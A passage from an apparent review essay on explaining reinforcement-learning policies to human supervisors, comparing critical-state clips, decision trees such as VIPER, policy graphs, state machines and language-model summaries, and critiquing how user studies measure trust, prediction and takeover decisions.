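Taking control needlessly is a sign of too little trust, but more trust is not always better. Suppose a car meets ten critical situations and handles eight of them. A passenger who always takes over makes eight wrong decisions, and one who never does makes two. A summary that only raised trust could turn the first passenger into the second, who makes fewer wrong decisions but doesn't intervene in either of the car's failures. A passenger with appropriate trust would take over only in those two situations.

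In the driving experiment, 60 people judged two policies. Policy A had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 steps on average. Policy B had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed only slightly more often, once every 640 steps, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that A could handle. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw a one-minute recording of each, and a third saw how each policy acted in random states. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

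People who saw the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). People in the other two groups were not. Trust ratings also tended to be lower for B than for A, but the differences were not significant, and people who saw random states rated the two policies about equally.

Seeing the critical states also raised trust in both policies, making people less likely to take control than those in the other groups, although B fails in at least two of the seven critical situations. Huang and colleagues defined appropriate trust as trusting A more than B, and their significance test combined all seven situations. The result therefore shows that people relied less on B, the weaker policy, than on A, but not that they knew where B would fail. A stricter test would compare how often people take over from B in the situations it handles and in those where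 it fails.

### Noticing when to take over

In both experiments, the researchers picked the situations and asked people whether they would step in. A real supervisor has to notice when to step in without being asked, often while doing something else. In the user study for *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a robot while also classifying objects, and found it hard to divide their attention. They mostly decided to intervene when the robot stopped, slowed down or returned to places it had already explored. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports similar behaviour from eight people who supervised simulated robots during training. Over about 2,000 recorded runs, the robots were making less progress just before a person took over than at other times.

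A supervisor has time to react when a robot stalls, but not when a car fails to brake, so they have to know beforehand that the car may fail. Summaries could help most with failures like the car's, but the studies of real interventions did not test them, and the studies that did test them left out people's reactions in real time.

Taking control is also useful only if the person then does better than the agent. In *Q-OIL*, people's corrections were often suboptimal. Studies should therefore measure what happens after people take over, as well as whether they took over at the right moment.

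### Predicting an agent in an unfamiliar room

Frost and colleagues tested whether people can predict an agent's behavior when it starts somewhere new. Their agents moved through a grid of four rooms. Each participant watched ten traces and then answered ten questions about the agent in the test conditions. One group saw random traces from the usual starting room, another saw traces containing the states where the policy's entropy was lowest, and a third saw traces that began after an explorer had moved the agent elsewhere.

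Frost and colleagues used two tasks. In the behaviour task, participants saw the agent in a room where it usually fails, and picked which of three videos showed what it did next. The other two videos showed hand-designed policies, one that always reached the goal and one that failed in a visibly different way. In the success task, participants predicted whether each of two agents would reach the goal from each of the four rooms. One agent succeeded only from the top-left room, and the other only from the bottom-right. The table shows the share of correct answers.

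| Traces shown | Behaviour task | Success task |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Lowest entropy | 15% | 64% |
| After guided exploration | 36% | 69% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

Guided exploration was significantly better than the alternatives on the behaviour task, with ten people in each group, but it only brought people up to the level of guessing. The 4 percent result is more striking, because people can score that far below chance only if something leads them to a wrong answer. Those participants had watched the agent only in a room where it does well, and most of them probably chose the video in which it reached the goal. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The new traces seem to have corrected this expectation without teaching people how the agent fails.

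The groups did not differ significantly on the success task. One likely reason is that the same assumption lowered accuracy less there. All the ordinary traces came from the top-left room, where one of the two agents succeeds and the other fails. If the questions were spread evenly over agents and rooms, someone who expected the same result everywhere would be right 25 percent of the time about the agent they had seen succeed and 75 percent about the one they had seen fail, or 50 percent overall.

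The success task also required people to remember what happened in each room. Ten traces spread over four equal-sized rooms give only two or three examples per room. Someone who ignored the traces and always answered "fail" would have been right 75 percent of the time, more often than any group was.

*Explaining robot policies* (2021) concludes that summaries of critical states help people understand a policy faster when there are many possible states, and that summaries of states the robot does not naturally visit are more effective when it will work in conditions unlike those it trained in.

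### Identifying a goal from strategic states

The user study in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* tested whether people could identify a policy's goal from its strategic states. It used two policies for a small version of Pac-Man, one rewarded for eating food ("Eat") and the other for eating the ghost ("Hunt"). Participants saw ten explanations made of strategic states and ten from Viper-D, a visual display of the rules in a decision tree that imitates the policy. For each explanation, they answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear".

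The researchers received 37 responses, mostly from people with technical backgrounds, and removed five as probable duplicates. Accuracy was significantly higher with strategic states (p = 0.01). Participants also rated them as more complete, sufficient, satisfying and easy to understand.

Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the third option, "Unclear", which participants chose for fewer than 5 percent of the strategic-state explanations and more than 25 percent of the Viper-D ones. If the researchers counted "Unclear" as a wrong answer, participants who guessed at random between the other two options on the remaining questions would be right at least 47.5 percent of the time with strategic states and at most 37.5 percent with Viper-D. A gap of ten points could arise even if participants learned nothing about the goal from either explanation.

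The researchers did not include HIGHLIGHTS in the study, explaining that it requires estimates of Q-values and that the states it selects are not necessarily ones the agent should aim for. But they did estimate Q-values for this game to illustrate that difference, so they could have included HIGHLIGHTS for comparison. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether strategic states are better than important states for identifying a goal.

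Someone can also identify the agent's goal without being able to predict its next move. A hunting Pac-Man has to eat a power pill before it can eat the ghost, so someone who correctly answers "Hunt" might expect it to head straight for the pill. In one of the examples, it moves away because the ghost is too close.

### Choosing what to ask

Gyevnar and Towers compare several questions with checkable answers. The simplest is what the agent will do next, which researchers can extend to its next several actions or the action it considers worst. But when a task takes hundreds of steps, predicting one step may reveal little about whether someone understands the agent's plan. Asking about sub-goals is more informative, but there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label sub-goals by hand. They can also ask what would have to change for the agent to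 act differently. A supervisor could use this knowledge directly, for example to recognise that a car will brake for a pedestrian only at a crosswalk.

The questions should be about states outside the summary, because people could answer the others from memory. Lage and colleagues chose a set of test states in which the agent took each action equally often, so that participants gained nothing by always naming the agent's most common action. In the grid world, they also left out states with several equally good actions. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a measure of how hard it is for a person to predict a robot's behaviour in a new environment. Researchers could use it to avoid a test made up of easy questions.

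### What people guess without an explanation

The score for random guessing is a poor substitute for a group that sees no explanation, because people don't guess at random. In Frost and colleagues' behaviour task, random guessing would score 33 percent, but someone who saw no traces and expected every agent to succeed would score 0 percent. A score of 36 percent might be a large improvement over a group of such people. The study had no group without traces, so the traces shown to the participants who scored 4 percent may have misled them or left their expectations unchanged.

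Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured these expectations indirectly. In this study, 100 people tried to tell which of four goals a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. One of the explanations, which Gyevnar and Towers suggest as a possible baseline, only described the agent's next action. Each goal was correct in 100 of the 400 questions with this explanation, but people answered "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times.

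When the agent was trying to survive, 46.5 percent of the answers were correct, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. More than half of that difference could come from a preference for sensible goals, because people who answered "survival" 36 percent of the time whatever they saw would have been right 36 percent of the time. Towers and colleagues suspect such a preference but say it needs more research.

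Some researchers try to weaken these expectations by disguising the task. Lage and colleagues changed the names of the disease and drugs in their HIV simulation. They also left Pac-Man out of their user study because they thought people would have more preconceptions about it. Disguising the task makes it easier to measure what people learn from the summary itself. But a passenger in a real car will have expectations about driving, so a summary also has to work for people with such expectations.

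Participants who receive no explanation may also experience the experiment differently. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), most of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which could have affected performance whatever the explanation said. A placebo group, which receives explanations that seem relevant but contain nothing useful, helps to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being shown one. In that study, people were about as satisfied with placebos as with explanations they could act on, so only their performance could show which explanations helped.

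### Scoring correct actions and mistakes separately

Predictions can be wrong by different amounts. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people the policies of two grid-world robots and asked them to draw the path each robot would take in new environments. One score recorded whether the path was optimal. The other, regret, measured how much less reward the path earned than the optimal one, so a path with one unnecessary step scored much better than one that crossed several costly squares.

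One group of participants practised by predicting paths, a second by predicting paths and explaining their predictions, and a third by explaining and correcting a wrong path based on earlier participants' mistakes. They took a test straight afterwards, and 30 took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Neither score differed significantly between the groups in either test. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly by the second test while the other group got worse, but these changes did not differ significantly either.

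Narayan could measure regret against the optimal path because the robots always took it. If the agent made mistakes, people would score well by predicting what it should do, so researchers would have to compare each prediction with what the agent actually did. Of the 25 participants who explained their reasoning, 15 mostly described rewards and costs, and they predicted better than most of the others. That advantage may disappear with an agent that often fails to achieve its goals, like the Frogger agent with limited vision.

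Suppose an agent acts sensibly in 90 of 100 test states and makes a mistake in the other 10. An optimistic viewer always predicts sensible play. An informed viewer, who has learned from a summary roughly where the agent struggles, predicts its action correctly in 80 of the 90 sensible states and 6 of the 10 others. In the remaining 10 sensible states, the informed viewer expects a mistake that doesn't happen.

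| Viewer | All states | Sensible actions | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Informed | 86% | 89% | 60% |

The optimistic viewer has the higher overall score but foresees none of the mistakes, and could have given the same answers without seeing a summary. The informed viewer's knowledge is more useful to a supervisor. Suppose a supervisor loses 10 points for each mistake they fail to prevent and 1 point for each needless takeover, and that taking control always prevents the mistake. The optimistic viewer never takes control and loses 100 points. The informed viewer loses 40 points for the four mistakes they miss and 10 for needless takeovers, or 50 in total. Someone who took control in every state would prevent all the mistakes but lose 90 points for needless takeovers, so neither the overall score nor the score for mistakes is enough on its own.

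A short test may include none of the agent's mistakes. If an agent errs in 10 percent of states, a test with nine randomly chosen questions, the number Lage and colleagues used, would include no mistakes 39 percent of the time. Researchers can deliberately include more. If the agent erred in half the test states, the optimistic viewer's overall score would fall to 50 percent. But participants might notice how often the agent fails and start to expect mistakes everywhere, which would raise their score for mistakes and lower their score for sensible actions. Reporting both scores would reveal this change even if the overall score stayed the same.

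## Comparison with decision trees, rules and policy graphs

Other methods replace clips with a small model of the policy, such as a decision tree or a graph. People can then look up the agent's next action in nearly every state instead of guessing it from a few examples.

### Fitting a decision tree to the policy

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, with an action at the end of each branch. For the runner, the first question might be whether the pursuer is within two squares, and the next whether it is on the left. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if the pursuer is within two squares and on the left, turn right".

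The simplest way to build a tree is to record the original policy and train the tree to choose the same actions. But once the tree makes a mistake, it may reach states that the original policy never visits, where it has had no training. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, therefore collects states that the imitating model reaches by itself. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extend it to concentrate on states where mistakes are costly. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

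1. The original policy plays some games, and the algorithm records each state and the policy's action there.
2. It gives every recorded state the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), using the original policy's values, and draws a training set in which states with larger weights appear more often.
3. It trains a decision tree on this set.
4. The tree plays the next games. The algorithm adds the states it reaches to the collection, labelled with the actions the original policy would have chosen.
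5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, it keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

If the original policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the weight in step 2 is the value gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. Bastani and colleagues justify the weight by proving that the reward a tree loses, compared with the original policy, equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states the tree visits, where a is the tree's action. The weight is the size of this difference when the tree chooses the worst possible action. In state B of the earlier example, where the actions were worth 5, −20, 4 and 4, the weight is 25, although a tree that chose the third action would lose only 1.

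In Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to match the original network's perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a cart. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

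Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check their rules. In a simplified Pong with one paddle, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a verification program found that it could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle might move back and forth and miss it. They added a rule for this case and proved that the repaired tree never loses, which no collection of clips could prove. But the original network did not make this mistake, so someone who had used the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had this weakness.

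### When a tree agrees with the policy in 95 percent of states

Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its agreement rate, sometimes called fidelity, which is the share of its actions that match the agent's. Suppose a recording of a self-driving car contains 1,000 states. The value gap is 1 in 980 of them and 50 in the other 20, where another vehicle cuts in. The table compares two trees that imitate the car.

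| Tree | Errors in ordinary states | Errors in dangerous states | Agreement | Agreement weighted by value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 20 | 95% | 48% |
| Second | 100 | 0 | 90% | 95% |

The first tree has the higher agreement rate but is wrong every time another vehicle cuts in. If the car brakes in those states and the tree predicts that it won't, someone who relies on the tree will distrust the car for no reason. If the tree predicts braking and the car doesn't brake, they may trust a car that is about to crash. Five clips of the states with the largest gaps would correctly show what the car does when a vehicle cuts in, but they wouldn't show what it does in the 980 ordinary states.

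VIPER's weighting favours the second tree but, like HIGHLIGHTS, relies on the agent's Q-values. If the car's Q-values don't reflect the danger, the dangerous states get little weight in training, and the tree may misrepresent the car's behaviour in the states where it is unsafe.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the agreement rate can rank policies in the wrong order. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. For one corridor length, a door just before the left end leads to a reward of 60, and the right end gives a reward between 59 and 60. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best one in 19 of its 20 decisions, but it walks past the door and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees in only 1 of its 20 decisions and earns almost as much as the best policy.

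Small errors also add up when someone uses a tree to predict several actions in advance. If a tree is right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts 10 consecutive actions correctly 60 percent of the time and 40 consecutive actions 13 percent of the time.

Clips could help expose a tree's errors. A tree is itself a policy, so Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm could compare it with the original agent and show the states where their different choices matter most.

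### Grouping states into a graph

In a policy graph, each node represents a group of states, and arrows show how the agent moves from one group to another. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build what they call abstract policy graphs from recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state:

1. The algorithm discards transitions in which the current policy would have acted differently, because the recordings may date from training.
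2. It groups the remaining states by action.
3. Within each group, it calculates the importance of every yes-or-no feature, |q₀ − q₁| × √(p₀p₁). Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values V(s) of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states.
4. It splits the group that has the most important feature into states with and without that feature, and repeats this until no importance exceeds a threshold.
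5. The probability on each arrow is the share of a group's transitions that lead to the next group.

Suppose a rescue robot's states have an average value of 10 with a full battery and 4 with a low one. If the battery is low in half the states of a group, the importance of this feature is 6 × 0.5 = 3. If it is low in only 1 percent of them, the importance is 6 × 0.01 = 0.06. With a threshold of 1, which Topin and Veloso used in their experiments, the algorithm separates the low-battery states in the first case but not in the second. The algorithm can therefore leave rare dangerous states grouped with safer ones, even when the danger lowers the value just as much as a common one.

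The graph may also combine states that differ in importance. The runner at the junction turns left and expects 19 points whether the pursuer is near or far. If the group contained only these two states, the pursuer's position would have an importance of 0, and the algorithm would keep them together, even though their value gaps are 19 and 1.9.

Topin and Veloso tested their method on a simulated manufacturing task in which the agent must make parts in the right order. The task had 32,768 states when there were 15 parts. A graph built from 10 percent of the unfinished states identified which features mattered to the agent with over 93 percent accuracy, and one built from 80 percent reached 98.7 percent. The graphs predicted future actions reliably when the task involved no chance. When used parts had a random chance of surviving, predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead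 they went.

Topin and Veloso attribute part of this error to the assumption that the next group depends only on the current one. If half of an agent's routes go from A through C to D and the other half go from B through C to E, the graph gives a 50 percent chance of reaching E after A and C, although the agent never takes that route. A recorded trace can't contain this error because it shows a route the agent took.

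The nodes in these graphs have no descriptions in plain language. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) labels its nodes with short descriptions supplied by users, such as "moving right slowly" or "high up on the left slope". It clusters fewer than 500 recorded steps by state, action and value. It chooses the number of nodes by balancing how well the graph accounts for the agent's values, how consistently the agent acts within each node, and how small the graph is. Other methods that Saulières describes put states in the same node if they satisfy the same descriptions. In CAPS, the descriptions affect only the labels, so poor descriptions make the graph harder to read but don't change its predictions.

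CAPS also highlights critical nodes, the ones with the lowest average entropy. Averaging can obscure a single critical state. For example, if 99 states in a node have an entropy of 1 and one has an entropy of 0, the node's average is 0.99. With fewer than 500 recorded steps, the graph may also miss rare events.

In four of five environments, the CAPS graphs agreed with the agents' actions about as often as two earlier kinds of graph, or more often, over about 2,000 simulation steps per environment. In the fifth, a grid world, Topin and Veloso's method agreed more often because it almost memorised the action for each state.

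### Turning a network's memory into a finite-state machine

Some policies use a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations and so can choose different actions for the same screen. A tree that uses only the current screen can't represent this. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts such a network into a finite-state machine, in which each memory state has one action, and the current memory state and the next observation determine the next memory state.

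Koul and colleagues train two small networks to compress the policy's memory and its observations into short codes of −1, 0 and 1. They insert these networks into the original one, retrain it if necessary, and run it to record which codes follow which. A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states. For Pong, this produced a state machine with three memory states and ten kinds of observation that still played perfectly. From the machines, they also found that the Bowling agent ignored the screen and followed a fixed sequence of moves, which they say is not obvious from watching it play.

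In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the conversion failed because of one rare action. After clearing the first board, the agent has to press a button to continue, and the machines didn't press it. They scored only 377 to 423 points, compared with the original agent's 773. A machine could match the original policy in almost every other state and still lose about half the points.

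Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging equivalent states makes state-machine diagrams hard to interpret, because one merged state can cover screens that look quite different to people. They kept the larger, unmerged machines and hid the stretches without decision points, which are points where the next state depends on the screen. One Breakout machine had 2,479 states but only four decision points.

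Danesh and colleagues then tested whether these decisions mattered by removing all but one branch at each. In seven Atari games without randomness, they could remove every choice with no loss of score. In LunarLander, they could remove only 11 of one machine's 195 decision points, and its score fell slightly. In a clip of Pac-Man avoiding a ghost, the agent appears to be reacting to the ghost, but in a game without randomness, a fixed sequence of moves could produce the same clip. A fixed sequence would not work in Amir and Amir's version, where the ghosts sometimes move at random.

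### What the viewer has to understand

The table compares traces with the two most common kinds of compact model.

| | Important-state traces | Decision tree | Policy graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | States in the clips | Every state | States that fit a node |
| Detail | The full situation and what follows | An action for each rule | Usual actions and next groups |
| What the viewer must understand | The display | The features and thresholds | The node labels and probabilities |
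| Typical error | A misleading selection | A wrong action | Merged states or impossible routes |

A model that covers every state can still be too large for a person to learn. A decision tree with 769 nodes contains 385 rules if every question has two answers. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always trace the rule that applies to a given state, but people can't work through a deep tree. Grouping states by action can also hide the agent's plan. In the Four Rooms grid, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* shows VIPER's groups scattered across the rooms, because the agent moves up or right in many unrelated places.

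Trees and graphs also need features that people understand. VIPER's Pong tree used the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, not the pixels of the screen. Viewers can follow a clip of Pong without such features being defined, though they may not notice which features the agent is using.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. VIPER's Pong experiment ran for 80 rounds of ten games and trained a tree in each round, whereas Amir and Amir chose their clips from 50 games. CAPS needs far less play. The running time of Topin and Veloso's algorithm grows in proportion to the number of transitions and, in the worst case, to the square of the number of features.

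Milani and colleagues warn that an imitating model may fail in situations missing from its training data, and that it explains the approximation rather than the original policy. A reader can't detect such errors from the tree alone, because a wrong rule looks the same as a correct one. Someone watching a clip sees what the agent did but may infer the wrong rule, as Frost and colleagues' participants did when they expected the agent to succeed everywhere.

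### Tests of trees and graphs with people

McCalmon and colleagues tested their graphs on 120 online workers using the hill-climbing task Mountain Car. Participants saw a still image and identified the matching node. The researchers then told them the correct node and asked what the agent would do next. One comparison group saw Topin and Veloso's graphs, another saw an earlier kind of graph that illustrates each node with pictures, and a third saw no graph.

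| Graph | Responses | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | not asked | 3% | not asked |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's summary gives success rates of 80 percent for CAPS and 10 percent for the next best method, but these figures come from only the 20 longest responses in each group. CAPS still has a large advantage when all responses are counted. Much of that advantage probably comes from the written labels, which neither of the other graphs had. The 3 percent score without a graph is well below the 33 percent expected from guessing among three actions, presumably because people thought the car should accelerate towards the goal instead of rocking back and forth. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting this expectation. Because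 participants knew the correct node when they predicted the action, the second question tested whether they could read the graph more than whether they could generalise from it.

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) later added each node's expected time to the goal and probability of failure. After asking three "what if" questions, at least 68.2 percent of participants felt more confident that they understood the agent. This doesn't show that they predicted its behavior better.

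Decision trees help some readers more than others. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's actions from a tree, a program or one of two written versions. On average, people with the tree answered 1.1 to 1.3 more questions correctly than those with the written versions. But among people with little computing experience, those with one of the written versions answered about 2.2 more correctly than those with the tree.

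When several agents work together, a viewer also has to know how they coordinate. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER's decision trees to multiple agents. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) instead summarises which agents complete each task and in what order. Its algorithm combines the agents' task lists from one episode into a diagram. If robot 1 does task A and then helps with C, while robot 2 does B and then helps with C, the diagram places both A and B before C but does not specify the order of A and B.

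A study of 20 people compared this method with policy graphs for the individual agents, placed side by side. Each participant used both methods and, for each one, answered six questions about two summaries. The questions covered whether certain robots can complete a task, which robots are most likely to complete it, and whether one task must always come before another. Participants answered an average of 4.25 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs, a significant difference (p ≤ 0.01). Of seven ratings, only completeness was significantly higher for the new summaries. Response times were similar.

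The side-by-side graphs highlighted each robot's most likely sequence of tasks, which can suggest a combination that the team never carries out. Suppose robot 1 does task A and robot 2 does task B in 40 percent of episodes. They do C and D in another 30 percent, and C and E in the remaining 30 percent. Robot 1 most often does C and robot 2 most often does B, but never in the same episode. The new summaries avoid this problem by showing the team's three most frequent plans.

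However, the researchers showed participants a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules instead of the diagrams themselves, so the simpler format may explain part of the improvement. Three plans may also cover very little of a larger team's behaviour. In a search-and-rescue simulation with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams. The researchers report an average of 8 nodes per diagram for this simulation and 534 nodes for the graphs, but each diagram covers one episode and the graphs cover all 100. Together, the 100 diagrams would contain about 800 nodes.

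No published study seems to have tested traces chosen by value gap against a decision tree or a policy graph. The closest is the Pac-Man study in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, where people identified the agent's goal more accurately from strategic states than from a tree. A direct test would have to control for memory, because people can consult a graph while they answer but have to remember a clip unless they can replay it. It should also score ordinary and dangerous states separately. Otherwise, a tree like the first one in the car example could score higher overall because of the 980 ordinary states, even though it misleads people about the 20 dangerous ones.

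## Comparison with written summaries and user queries

A clip shows what an agent did, and the viewer has to find the pattern. A written summary can state the pattern, for example that the agent keeps to the right-hand wall, and people don't first have to learn how to read a tree or a graph. But the statement may be false, and readers can't tell that from its wording.

### Describing a policy with a language model

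SySLLM, the system in *From Actions to Words*, uses a large language model to write a summary of a whole policy:

1. The agent plays 50 episodes, or five in longer games, and a program turns every observation and action into a caption. A caption might state that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left.
2. The language model receives the captions and rewards, a description of the environment, and instructions to summarise the agent's behaviour.
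3. If there is too much text for the model to process at once, it summarises the captions in parts and then summarises the summaries.
4. The model writes several drafts, and a second model converts each draft into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
5. The program averages these lists, ranks the drafts by their distance from the average, and selects the one in the middle of the ranking.

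In *SySLLM*, an earlier version of the paper, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used ten drafts and chose the one that was fifth closest to the average. They explain that the closest drafts tend to make general statements, while the most distant ones include details that apply only in particular situations. This rule avoids unusual drafts but doesn't check accuracy, so a mistake that appears in all ten drafts will also appear in the summary.

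The summary also depends on the captions, which the researchers produced with hand-written rules for each environment. If the captions leave out how fast an obstacle is moving, the language model can't detect that the agent reacts to its speed.

The researchers used SySLLM to summarise seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and two in Crafter, a survival game that resembles Minecraft. Three of the MiniGrid agents had to unlock a door. One saw a 7-by-7 area and succeeded in 93 percent of episodes, a short-sighted one saw a 3-by-3 area and succeeded in 77 percent, and one acted at random and never succeeded. SySLLM's summary described the short-sighted agent as following the right-hand wall and walking forward until something blocked its way.

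The researchers compare some of these claims with performance figures, but the figures are weak evidence. For example, the researchers cite the 93 percent success rate to support the claim that the first agent turns towards the nearest key or door. An agent that searched the room in a fixed order might succeed just as often. Counting how often the agent turned towards the nearest key or door would test the claim directly.

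### What experts can verify in two minutes

To check the language model's summaries of eight agents, six graduate students who had trained such agents wrote their own, with three students per agent. For each summary, a student watched a video of about 120 seconds and followed the same guidelines as the language model. The researchers split all the summaries into single points and scored each comparison 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match.

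Recall measures the share of the students' points that also appeared in SySLLM's summary. Precision measures the share of SySLLM's points that the students confirmed. If a student had not mentioned a point, the researchers showed it to them and asked whether they agreed. Recall averaged 0.840 and ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 across the agents, while precision averaged 0.839 and ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. Scores varied more across individual students. For the first door-opening agent, SySLLM's summary covered half of one student's points and 92 percent of another's.

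Two minutes of video are enough to see that an agent avoids lava, but they can hardly confirm SySLLM's claim that one Crafter agent's behaviour varied little between episodes. Such a short video could also easily miss the first door-opening agent's failures, which occurred in only 7 percent of episodes.

All three students rejected the language model's claim that one agent frequently checks for walls. A video can show an agent avoiding walls but not whether it checks for them, so the claim was a guess about the agent's inner workings stated as an observation.

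The precision score may be too high, because people readily agree with a plausible sentence. Mixing in some plausible but false points would show how often this happens. General statements also raise the score. For example, "the agent avoids lava" is true of any agent that plays the game well.

The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023 and is far behind the models available in late 2026. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how accurate a current model's summaries would be. A better model could process more episodes at once and would probably make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't report anything missing from the captions.

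### Why people preferred the text

In the user study, 192 people watched two minutes of an agent's play and then judged a written SySLLM summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of the same agent. Of these participants, 75.5 percent found the written summary the better guide to the agent's overall behaviour. Participants also rated it higher on all eight scales, including clarity, usefulness and accuracy.

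In the second task, each participant used only one of the two formats to pick out the agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and they did not differ significantly for any of the three door-opening agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). Neither format had the higher accuracy for all three agents. The comparison could have missed a real difference between the formats. If the groups were equal in size and about 70 percent of people answered correctly, a true difference of 10 percentage points would produce a significant result only about a third of the time.

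The preference shows that people found the text easier to use and more convincing. With the short-sighted agent, the text also made them significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

Admoni and colleagues quote comments that suggest a reason for the preference. Several participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. One thought that it revealed the code the agent was using, such as a strategy of always turning right at a wall. But the agent had learned by trial and error, and nobody had programmed such a strategy into it. The language model had received only captions of the agent's behaviour, so some participants valued the text for information that the model did not have.

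### Turning the text into rules

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, give the language model a much smaller job. It only translates a user's question, such as when the agent will tilt an antenna upwards, into a database query. A fixed procedure then writes the answer from about 10,000 recorded steps:

1. It divides each feature of the state into levels, such as low, medium and high.
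2. It collects the states in which the agent took the action in question and groups similar ones together.
3. In each group, it discards the rarest states and keeps the features that have the same level in all the others.
4. It inserts these features into a template. The answer might be that the agent tilts the antenna upwards when interference is low and throughput is high, or when the signal is weak.

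They also tried three language models for the last step, but the models left out some of the data and described the rest inaccurately.

To check the text, Terra and colleagues turn it into rules that can choose actions in the agent's environment. If the same condition appears under two actions, the rules choose the action the agent took more often in that condition. If a state fits no condition, the rules use the nearest one. The researchers measure how often the rules choose the agent's recorded action and how much reward the rules earn on their own. They also count the states that no condition covers and the conditions that appear under more than one action.

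They tested the method on CartPole, LunarLander, Mountain Car and a simulation of mobile-phone antennas. With six levels per feature, the rules matched the agent's action about 80 percent of the time on average, and a full explanation contained about 21 conditions. In Mountain Car, the best version matched the agent's action 94 percent of the time. An earlier method produced no explanation for Mountain Car or CartPole because it divided features only into high and low, and every combination of levels occurred with at least one of the actions.

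As with decision trees, closer agreement with the agent doesn't guarantee more reward. In the antenna task, rules that agreed with the agent 80 percent of the time earned 10.1 points, while simpler rules that agreed 70 percent of the time earned 10.9. The agent earned 11.1. Reward shows whether the rules could replace the agent, not whether they describe it faithfully, since following a faithful description of an agent that often crashes should lead to crashes too.

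The agreement figures are probably too high because the researchers calculated them on the same recorded steps they used to generate the text. Testing the rules on new episodes would show whether the text also describes situations outside the recording.

### Testing claims by changing the state

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAX, a method that answers questions about an agent in a particular situation, such as why it makes a pickaxe instead of a sword. A language model first drafts an answer freely, using several explanation tools. One tool is a version of HIGHLIGHTS that lists the five steps with the highest importance scores in the current episode. The model then splits the draft into claims and tests the uncertain ones on the agent.

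Suppose the draft states that the agent is making a stone pickaxe to mine iron. The model can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the model drops or rewrites the claim. The model may not use HIGHLIGHTS for these tests, because a large value gap doesn't show what the agent would do in a changed state.

Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, with 41 questions about three Crafter agents. One agent seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model writes five predictions of what the agent would do if the state changed in a certain way. The benchmark makes each change, runs the agent, and counts the correct predictions. A language model also rates how fluent the explanation is, from 0 to 1.

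| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the tools | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 14% | 0.99 |
| Tools, no checking | 17% | 0.99 |
| Tools, model reconsiders its draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| Tools, model tests its claims (FAX) | 46% | 0.97 |

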